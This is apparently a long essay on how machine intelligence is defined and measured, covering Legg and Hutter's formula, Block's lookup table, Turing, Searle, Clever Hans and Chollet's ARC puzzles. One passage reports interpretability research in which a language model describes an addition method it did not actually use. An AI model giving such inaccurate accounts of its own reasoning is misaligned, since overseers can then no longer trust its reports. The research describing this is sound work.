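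Legg and Hutter suggest that the human brain is so specialised for human senses that a person might not score very high on their formula compared to some learning algorithms. If the formula ranked a learning program from 2007 above a person, its definition of intelligence would be far from what people mean by the word.

### The ranking depends on the programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. A task about sorting lists has a short description in a language with a sorting command and a longer one in a language without it. The language used in the formula is called the reference machine. Formally, it is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

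Suppose the only environments are a coin game, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns the full reward in the coin game and nothing in the other two, while agent B does the reverse.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Complexity and weight, original machine | Complexity and weight, new machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1 | 0 | 1 bit, 0.5 | 3 bits, 0.125 |
| Maze | 0 | 1 | 2 bits, 0.25 | 1 bit, 0.5 |
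| Card game | 0 | 1 | 3 bits, 0.125 | 2 bits, 0.25 |

On the original machine, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, so A is more intelligent. Although neither agent has changed, A scores 0.125 and B scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 on the new machine, so B is more intelligent.

The choice of machine can change the formula's rankings, although mathematicians often treat that choice as harmless. They do so because one machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so switching machines never adds more than the translator's length to any complexity. But the formula puts complexity in an exponent, so each added bit halves the weight. In the example, no complexity changes by more than two bits, yet the ranking reverses. A translator of 100 bits, about as long as twelve typed letters, allows a weight to change by a factor of roughly 10^30.

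Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change with the machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, and they hoped someone would find a uniquely natural machine. Hutter still called the measure "formal, objective" in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012).

### How far the dependence goes

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved otherwise in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each one as the formula does, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher than AIXI on AIXI's own reference machine.

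Leike and Hutter asked what happens on a badly chosen machine. Their example starts with any behaviour that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left of two buttons. An environment they call "hell" acts normally as long as the agent presses left, but gives no reward ever again once the agent presses anything else. Suppose the machine's weights give hell a probability of 99% and leave 1% for the normal mixture of environments.

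If AIXI expects a reward of 0.3 from pressing left, it will press left, because it expects at most 0.01 from pressing right. It believes that pressing right has a 99% chance of earning nothing and would otherwise earn at most 1. Everything it then observes fits hell and the normal mixture equally well, so its estimate of hell's probability stays at 99%, and it never finds out that pressing right would not have led to hell.

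The same construction works for any computable behaviour, however foolish. An agent that always presses left can therefore score close to the maximum when measured with the bad machine. An AIXI built on that machine can also score close to the minimum when measured with the original one. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

The choice of machine matters much less for a program that only makes predictions than for one that acts. A forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever it predicted today, so it makes only a limited number of mistakes because of a poor starting point. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and a bad enough starting point can stop it from ever taking the actions it would learn from.

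Defenders of the formula can fairly call these machines contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call one of theirs unnatural. But excluding unnatural machines requires a standard of naturalness, and they report that nobody is close to finding one. Their proof doesn't show how much the scores of agents that people actually build would differ between two sensible machines.

### Approximating a number that nobody can compute

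Even once the machine is chosen, nobody could calculate Υ. Proving that a program is the shortest one for some environment would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. The formula specifies the tasks, the scoring and the weights, but because nobody can carry out the procedure, it is not an operational definition by Bridgman's standard.

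Legg and Hutter accept this and defend it with a comparison to randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern, and no list of tests can check for every pattern. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think it is better to keep the clean definition and improve the tests. The same reasoning counts against Boring's definition, because a program written for the questions on an intelligence test could do well on the test and be useless at anything else.

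One usable test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, already existed in 2007. Its measure of complexity is computable because it also counts a program's running time. Test takers give the next letter in a sequence, and each question is assigned a complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j" (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter objected that the C-Test involves only prediction, while succeeding in the world also requires action.

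In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a test in which the agent acts. They generated programs at random, treated each one as an environment, let the agent interact with it and averaged the rewards. The average needs no weights because each extra bit in a program halves the chance of generating it, so short programs turn up more often. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient and used it to score several artificial agents.

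They used BF, a programming language with only eight commands, as the reference machine, and added a command that writes a random symbol. They discarded the roughly 10% of programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They ran each remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

Legg and Veness acknowledge that their choice of machine affects which agents score well. There is no standard universal machine, and one modelled on the programming language Lisp would favour agents that are good with lists. A very simple machine like theirs gives more weight to small abstract puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. They also describe a machine complex enough to resemble the real world, on which each challenge would be as likely as it is in life. That would bring the score closer to what people care about, but the designer would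 then be choosing weights from experience of one particular world, which the original formula was supposed to avoid.

### The no-free-lunch objection

Some critics say that no agent can be universally intelligent. Bruce Edmonds bases this claim on David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem (1997). Under the theorem, all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally.

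For example, suppose a program has seen the digits 0 and 0 and must guess the next one. If the sequences 000 and 001 are equally likely, any guess is right half the time. The same is true whatever the first two digits were, so a program that looks for patterns does no better than one that ignores them.

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply, because their weights are not equal. Long runs of zeros have more weight than irregular sequences of the same length, and looking for patterns helps under this weighting. They acknowledge that someone might prove a related theorem that limits all computable agents, but they knew of none.

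The reply is mathematically correct, and it shows how much the ranking of agents depends on the weights. The theorem implies that no agent is better than any other across an unbiased collection of problems, so ranking one above another requires a view about which problems matter more. Legg and Hutter give simpler problems more weight, and the reference machine determines which problems are simpler.

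### Do limited resources belong in the definition?

Several definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection mention limited resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote of using limited resources, including time, optimally, and the AI researcher Pei Wang wrote of adapting "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter consider such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if the limits are unavoidable, every real agent has them and the definition need not mention them. If the limits are avoidable and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent.

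Legg and Hutter add that people don't usually judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Efficiency, meaning getting the most intelligence from a given amount of computing, is a worthwhile goal for engineers, but Legg and Hutter see it as a separate one.

The rat is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but not against taking speed into account. In the formula, the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so an agent that thinks for a century before every move scores the same as one that makes the same moves at once. A real agent's small memory will affect its moves and so its score, but its slowness will not affect either. Boring, who compared intelligence to power, would have ranked the slow agent lower, and so would most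 people.

The dispute also affects which agent ranks highest. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, AIXI gets the highest possible score, but nobody can build it because no computer can carry out its calculations. Legg and Hutter accept this because they want an ideal to compare real agents with. Wang considers coping with too little knowledge and computing power part of intelligence, and AIXI never lacks computing power. Legg and Hutter's measure suits someone who wants to know what a system can achieve regardless of the resources it uses, but someone choosing between systems on a fixed budget also needs to know what resources each one requires.

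### Where the goals come from

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the formula takes for granted an agent with a clear boundary, an environment outside it and a goal. They argue that general intelligence begins earlier, with forming or identifying the problems to be solved, as when a baby gradually comes to distinguish things in the world and to want some of them. They also argue that no agent could have a universal goal, since any action that serves some goals will harm others.

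Legg and Hutter partly anticipated this. They admit that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent, but they put the goal into the environment for simplicity. They did not want the agent to control its own rewards, because the perfect agent could then give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

Weinbaum and Veitas also claim that the definition excludes environments that contain other intelligent agents. This seems too strong, because a computable environment can contain other computable agents. Their point about goals is better. The formula gives an agent no credit for finding a worthwhile problem unless the environment already rewards finding problems.

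### Success without a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) still define intelligence as success but drop Legg and Hutter's single score. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They deny that anyone can place all intelligent beings on one scale without arbitrary choices.

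Suppose Model X weights and scores every type of task and gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible but gives a very different result. The usual solution is to take human abilities as the standard, which they consider unprincipled. People cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and their plans fail immediately in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. Blaming a language model for failing in a desert without electricity would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming a person for swimming badly.

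Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", brilliant at some things and poor at others in combinations that no person shows. One of their examples is the image classifier, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to see. Critics often conclude from such mistakes that the classifier never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence. A bizarre mistake on one kind of task is weak evidence about how an AI will do on other kinds, and so is a high score on an IQ test.

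Leike and Hutter's result shows why Legg and Hutter's weights do not answer these objections, even though the weights come from mathematics and make no reference to people. Every reference machine is a Model X, and for any two agents with different strengths, another machine can reverse their ranking. Simplicity narrows the choice only after someone has decided whose description of the world counts as simple.

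Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is weaker when abilities are correlated. If agents that do well at one task usually do well at the others, most sets of weights will produce similar rankings, so the choice hardly matters. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept a version of this, saying that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. Spearman found that people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. Researchers would have to measure whether the same is true across very different AI systems, and the answer could change as the systems change.

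### When one agent does better everywhere

Some comparisons don't need agreed weights. Suppose three robots attempt three tasks:

| Robot | Planning a route | Translating a letter | Folding laundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

P does better than Q at every task, so P has the higher total under any weights that aren't negative. P also has a higher total than R under equal weights, but R has the higher total if laundry is weighted heavily enough. Mathematicians call a ranking like this a partial ordering because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

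Arbitrary weights do not make every claim of greater intelligence arbitrary. If a company's new model beats its old one on every task that anyone cares about, Model X and Model Y will both rank the new one higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, since they reject only the single scale.

However, the ordering becomes less useful as the list of tasks grows, because one task at which Q beats P is enough to leave them unranked. Leike and Hutter prove that, over all computable environments, no agent can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. At the first point where two agents would act differently, for either agent, some environment rewards it and punishes the other.

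Even the modest rankings in Legg and Hutter's article do not meet this standard. Legg and Hutter rank an agent that remembers the last two turns above one that remembers only the last turn, because the first can pick up every pattern that the second can. But the agent with the longer memory has a larger table to fill, so it may learn the simplest patterns more slowly and earn less where early rewards matter.

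A partial ordering therefore needs a limited list of environments, and someone has to choose it, though this is still easier than choosing exact weights. Another option is to limit the range of weights. The chess program described earlier scores 1 at chess and 0 at nine other tasks, while the person scores 0.5 at all ten. Neither does better at everything, but the person has the higher weighted score whenever chess gets less than half the total weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on this kind of agreement across weights when they grant that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". That concession allows more ranking than their remarks about arbitrariness suggest, at least where the plausible sets of weights agree.

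### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the idea that people are the model of general intelligence. In a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he called human intelligence very specialised and gave the example of eyesight. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If a surgeon could reconnect them in a random order, the brain would receive the same information, but LeCun doubts that it could learn to see well, because it relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points.

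He supports this with a counting argument. Three fibres that are each on or off can form 8 patterns, and there are 2^8, or 256, ways to sort those patterns into two groups. With a million fibres, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways, and a brain could learn only a vanishingly small fraction of them. LeCun thinks people believe their own intelligence is general because they only consider problems they can imagine.

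Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI company DeepMind with Legg and others, publicly accused LeCun in December 2025 of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain is extremely general in the sense that its design could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also pointed out that people invented chess and modern science with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun replied that they disagreed mostly about words. He agreed that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but said that person would be hopelessly inefficient at most of them.

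Hassabis and LeCun are again disagreeing about resource limits. Hassabis sets the limits aside when he calls the brain general, as Legg and Hutter do in their definition, while LeCun insists on them. LeCun's count also treats every way of sorting patterns as equal, as the no-free-lunch theorem does, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula would give almost no weight to nearly all of them. Describing one random reordering of a million fibres takes about 18 million bits, so failing to cope with it would barely lower a brain's score.

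Giving simpler tasks more weight doesn't fully answer the objection to human generality, though. Some reorderings would scatter neighbouring points all over the nerve but still follow a short arithmetical rule, so they would have far more weight, and people would probably fail at them just as badly. A person is still more general than a chess program on any list of tasks that either man would likely accept. Whether that makes people "general" without qualification depends on how much weight one gives to tasks that no person has ever needed to do.

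## Block's lookup table that passes every conversation test

Legg and Hutter disagree with Chilson and Schwitzgebel about whether intelligence has a single scale, but all four judge an agent by what it does. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no amount of successful behaviour is enough to make a system intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how the system produces that behaviour. His example is a machine that can hold a sensible conversation on any subject by looking up every reply in an enormous list.

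### Turing's imitation game

Block was attacking an idea that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began by asking whether machines can think. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the word "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

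Typed messages hide looks and voices but leave room for almost any subject, so the game tests success at many tasks. In Turing's sample conversation, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer to the sum, 105,621, comes after about 30 seconds and is 100 too low. A slow, slightly wrong answer is good play, because Turing assumed the best strategy was to answer as a person would. He admitted that this put machines at a disadvantage, since one might think in a way very unlike ours and lose. He therefore treated winning as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary.

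People are easy to fool, though. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it could ask what else came to mind about their father. Block reports that Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. In *A test of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says that "really dumb chatbots" met Turing's criterion decades ago.

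More recent programs do much better than ELIZA. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with 23% for ELIZA.

Block wanted an argument that would work however good the judges were, so he first improved the definition he was attacking. If intelligence means passing Turing's test, the test can never be wrong, which is an old problem with operational definitions. Judges might also reject an intelligent machine because its style is mechanical. Block therefore dropped the judges and assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply. He also based the definition on what a system can do rather than what it tends to do, because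 a paralysed person or someone pretending to be stupid can still be intelligent. He ended up defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

### The machine and the argument

Block imagined a team of programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a remark, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. After the person's second remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

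The argument runs as follows:

1. According to the improved definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.
2. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a team could in principle list all the sensible ones.
3. A machine that searches this list has the capacity described in step 1.
4. The machine is not intelligent. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
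5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

Block's conclusion, which he calls psychologism, is only that at least one way of producing intelligent-looking behaviour doesn't count as intelligence. He thinks searching a list is one such way. Psychologism doesn't require machines to think as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, make films we enjoy and write for our journals, but whose minds work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

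Block extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. Eyes that send the brain pictures made of black and white dots could send only a finite number of different pictures in a given time. A robot with such eyes could therefore look up its movements in a table too.

### How big the table would be

We can estimate the table's size for a conversation of 1,000 characters (fewer than 200 words). An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows 27^1,000 different strings, or about 10^1,431. Nearly all of these are gibberish. Legg and Hutter report that people predict English text well enough to compress it to about one bit per character, which leaves roughly 2^1,000, or 10^301, ordinary conversations.

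The machine needs only one reply to each remark, so we can also ignore variation in its half of the conversation. If the questioner types 500 of the characters, about 2^500, or 10^150, conversations remain. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A complete table would be even larger, because the machine also has to reply sensibly to gibberish. Block's own estimate for an hour-long test is 10^1,500.

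### Does an impossible machine refute anything?

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If someone defined a grandmother as a woman with grey hair, an imaginary grandmother with red hair would refute the definition. Turing could hardly object to an imaginary machine, since he had asked whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well in his game and allowed them as much storage as they needed.

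However, some people who define intelligence by success follow Carnap in wanting a concept that is useful to science, even if it doesn't match the ordinary one or fit every imaginable case. Block anticipated this defence. He said it would carry some weight if anyone had given the slightest reason to expect better theories from defining intelligence as the capacity for sensible replies, and he took the record of behaviourist psychology as evidence that such a definition would not produce them. A researcher today could reply that defining intelligence by success makes it possible to compare very different systems before anyone understands how they work. That is a practical advantage, though it falls short of the laws and predictions Carnap hoped for.

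Block also suggests ways to shrink the machine. It could use Basic English, which has only 850 words. It could also imitate an ordinary person, who would misread questions, get bored and complain about the test, so a smaller table and some of ELIZA's tricks might be enough. But even 850 words can form about 10^293 strings of 100 words, and Block admits that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

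### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. Critics may object that this would be true of any machine. Block answers that programmers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and what it then did with them would show its own intelligence. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun for that exact conversation.

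Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance in the man's games comes from his opponents. A two-way radio also gives sensible replies that come from someone else, but that person has to hear the questions, whereas the machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began.

Block says in a footnote that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing is so simple. He therefore rejects the suggestion that the fault lies in where the replies came from, and that we should credit the intelligence to the machine and its programmers together. This means Step 4 depends on the simplicity of the lookup, and the comparisons with chess and radio support it less than they seem to.

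Block admits that he can't say how rich the processing has to be. He replies that we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we didn't have a better one. That is fair for a case as clear as paper clips, but Block has no further argument for someone who isn't sure that the lookup machine lacks intelligence.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, step 3 fails and the machine is not a counterexample to a definition based on behaviour. A machine whose list was completed last year can't say anything sensible about this week's news. This difference in behaviour doesn't show that the machine lacks intelligence because, as Block points out, a castaway who had been on an island for 25 years couldn't either,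 and would still be intelligent.

A more promising difference is that the machine runs out of replies when the hour is up. Block answers that people die, so they can't pass a test of unlimited length either. His critic can reply that death interrupts a person's ability to converse, whereas the machine has reached the end of its list. Block accepts this difference, but points out that to describe what people could do with unlimited memory and patience, we have to separate their language ability from their memory and motivation. Separating them relies on facts about inner workings, which the critic was trying to avoid.

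### Machines small enough to build

The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. On this view, we could define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without such an explosion. The lookup machine would no longer qualify. Legg and Hutter mention David Dowe's similar proposal that a machine must have a compressed representation of its subject.

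Block points out that this concedes his conclusion, because it adds a condition on how the system works inside. He also asks whether an intelligent system must avoid the explosion or only postpone it for long enough. People may only postpone it, so the stricter condition might exclude them. The looser condition might count a version of his machine as intelligent.

Block is right that the new definition no longer concerns behaviour alone. But the size of the table still matters when we judge real machines. A computer that replies sensibly to thousands of unanticipated remarks can't be searching a list of whole conversations, because the list wouldn't fit inside it. It must be working out at least some of its replies. Behaviour can therefore be strong evidence about inner processes, even if it doesn't define intelligence.

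Passing a conversation test is much weaker evidence about which processes are at work. Block imagines a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. This machine could run for years without having to search an exploding number of possibilities, yet he thinks it would only be mimicking your thought. He admits that he hasn't fully argued for this, and the case is much less convincing than the table, because the calculation would follow every step your brain takes, and many philosophers would count that as thinking.

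### What Legg and Hutter say to Block

Legg and Hutter answer Block, "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". They don't mind whether a high score comes from a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, and they call their approach "unabashedly functional".

Their formula couldn't exclude lookup tables anyway. For any agent that follows fixed rules, a table could list what the agent would do in every situation it could meet in the first million turns. Following that table would earn the same reward as the agent over those turns. Since total reward in each environment is limited, a long enough table can come as close as we like to the agent's full score.

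Part of the disagreement is over what "intelligence" means. Block says he means the possession of thought or reason, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter want a scale for comparing agents. An engineer who needs to know what a system can achieve would treat the table and a thinker with the same behaviour alike, but someone who wants to know whether the system reasons would not. Legg and Hutter also claim to capture the concept of machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense", however, and usefulness to engineers doesn't establish that.

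Inner workings also matter to the engineer when the behaviour is only partly known. Block stipulates that his machine gives a sensible reply to every possible remark, so we have nothing left to predict. We see only a sample of a real system's behaviour, and what it does next may depend on how it produced that sample.

### Searle's Chinese room

Block's machine is often discussed together with the Chinese room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write replies in Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

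Searle's conclusion is broader than Block's. Block objects to one very simple kind of processing, and he thinks some systems that manipulate symbols by rules are intelligent. Searle's argument applies to every program, however sophisticated, because the man could follow its rules without learning Chinese. A program that reasoned its way to each answer could therefore be intelligent by Block's standard and still understand nothing by Searle's. A common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

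Legg and Hutter reply that understanding matters to them only if it changes what an agent can do, in which case their measure already covers it. They aren't sure how anyone could define understanding that has no such effect. This reply is consistent with their definition, but it doesn't answer Searle's question.

Language models have revived both arguments. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* makes a point close to Searle's, that models can appear to understand language without understanding it as people do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current AI is generally intelligent by reasonable standards. In *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, the philosopher Edward Feser responds that their evidence amounts to a stale appeal to the Turing test, which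 can't distinguish intelligence from clever simulation.

Feser is right that conversation alone can't settle, in principle, whether a machine is intelligent or only simulating intelligence. But Block described exactly how his machine worked and why that was too simple to count as intelligence. Anyone who calls a language model a simulation also needs to explain how it works, and the explanation can't be that it looks up replies in a table of conversations.

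### Clever Hans

A horse in Berlin named Clever Hans posed a similar problem in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof, and his owner, a retired mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse arithmetic. In an example from Poundstone's *Horse sense about AI*, von Osten asked for the date of the Friday after Tuesday the eighth, and Hans correctly tapped 11 times. According to FutureLearn, an online course provider, a commission that included zoologists, teachers and a circus manager tested Hans in 1904 and found no trickery.

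The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who told the story in *Clever Hans* (1911), then varied whether Hans could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. Horse Journals' *Clever Hans* reports that Hans was correct 89% of the time when he could see von Osten and von Osten knew the answer, but 6% of the time when von Osten didn't know it. Pfungst found that Hans was responding to tiny movements questioners made as the taps approached the right number, and that von Osten didn't know he was making them.

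The commission was right that nobody was cheating, but it had not determined whether Hans was working out the answers or picking up cues from people who knew them. Pfungst did so by finding conditions in which the two explanations predicted different taps. No test within the hour could show whether Block's machine was thinking or looking up its replies, since they would be sensible under all conditions. Hans was more like Block's two-way radio, because he needed someone present who knew the answer.

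For this reason, Hans is no counterexample to the success definition. A horse that can do sums only while watching someone who knows the answer succeeds in fewer environments than one that can do them alone, so he counts as less intelligent under the definition. His case shows the risk of testing too few conditions. He also had a real skill, because he noticed movements that the people around him had missed. The Hinternet's *Horse Sense* reports that Pfungst did not deny the horse's abilities, only that they were what they appeared to be.

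The same method works on language models. Kearns's example is to change the names in an arithmetic problem, which don't affect the answer. A model that keeps its score after the change has passed a harder test, though it might still depend on some other cue that nobody has thought to vary.

### How one language model adds

Researchers can also look inside a language model. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two parallel processes, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and one that worked out its last digit from the final digits, 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

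Lindsey and colleagues compare the part that finds the last digit to a lookup table, but it is very different from Block's. A table of the 100 pairs of digits gives the last digit of the sum of any two whole numbers, including numbers nobody has added before. The model also used this part outside arithmetic problems, for example to predict the year of a journal issue from its volume number. Looking up stored answers can therefore be one step in a general procedure, so finding a table inside a system doesn't establish that the system lacks intelligence in Block's sense.

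The model's account of its own method was still wrong, and this could not be seen from its answer of 95. The researchers also report that their tracing method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

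## Chollet's puzzles and the difference between skill and learning

François Chollet, then at Google, judged a machine by how it acquired its skills, rather than by how it produces its answers, as Block did. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that even great skill at many tasks doesn't show intelligence, because the system's makers may have supplied the skill. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns, and published a thousand puzzles to test this.

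Chollet found two ideas in Legg and Hutter's definition. "Achieve goals" refers to skill, while "a wide range of environments" suggests an ability to handle tasks that nobody prepared the agent for. Psychologists draw a similar line between crystallised intelligence (what someone has already learned) and fluid intelligence (the ability to deal with something new). Chollet thought AI researchers kept measuring skill while hoping to build machines that could adapt.

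### Buying skill

Developers can "buy" skill, in Chollet's phrase, by building knowledge into a system. An engineer can solve a question from an IQ test and write a program that gives the solution. The engineer did the thinking, and Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

Developers can also give a program skill by supplying more training data. Chollet imagines a program with a table that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its move. If the developers can generate as much play as they like, they can fill the table until the program plays as well as they want. Unlike Block's table, this one also works for situations that aren't stored in it, but only if they are similar to stored ones, so it would be useless in a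 different game.

Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the online battle game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. But it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Such programs impress people because the same skill in a person would be a sign of broader ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that work for other things too. We can't assume that a machine that plays well has such abilities. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, complained that whenever a computer managed something new, critics said it wasn't thinking. Drawing on this difference between people and machines, Chollet replies that the intelligence belonged to the researchers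 who created the program, not to the program.

Chollet's argument is strongest against high scores on tasks that the developers knew about in advance. A defender of the success definition can answer that a fair test should use tasks the developers have never seen, since skills programmed in or trained for known tasks won't help much with new ones. Chollet agrees, but he also asks how much knowledge and practice the system needed to reach its score.

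### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. In simplified form, his formula is:

Intelligence = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

- The scope is the set of tasks that count. The full formula also weights each task by how much we value it.
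- Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that is still missing after the system has found the simplest rule that fits its training.
- Priors, also from 0 to 1, are the share of the solution that the system contained before it started learning.
- Experience is the amount of relevant information in the training that was new to the system.

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these. Suppose a program has to label points on a line after training on two examples, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are "true" and negative numbers are "false". This rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that the simplest account of the past may leave out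 something that matters later. Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, favours agents that prefer simple explanations.

Now suppose two systems both reach 80% on the same task, one after 3 examples and the other after 100,000. A third system also needs only 3 examples, but its developers had already built in most of the solution. With invented figures, the formula gives:

| System | Examples | Skill | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
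|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Slow learner | 100,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Prepared system | 3 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.025 |

A test of skill would rank all three equally, but the formula rates the quick learner eight times as high as the slow one. The formula measures experience by information rather than by the number of examples, so the gap isn't 33,000-fold. A repeated example counts again only if the learner hasn't already absorbed it. The prepared system comes last because it had almost nothing left to work out. Someone who watched only the training and the test could not tell the prepared system from the quick learner.

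Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. The choice of programming language affects the result less, because the lengths appear as ratios. A 100-bit program that translates between two languages is only 1% of the length of a 10,000-bit solution, but it could change a weight in Legg and Hutter's formula by a factor of 10^30. Someone still has to choose the tasks and their values, which Chollet admits is subjective. He argues that general AI should be compared with people on tasks that matter to people.

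### An ARC puzzle

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses grids of coloured squares. In one puzzle, each example is a pair of grids. The input grid shows part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the output grid, the line continues until it touches the obstacle and rebounds. The test-taker has to infer the rule from the examples and draw the output for a new grid, with every square correct.

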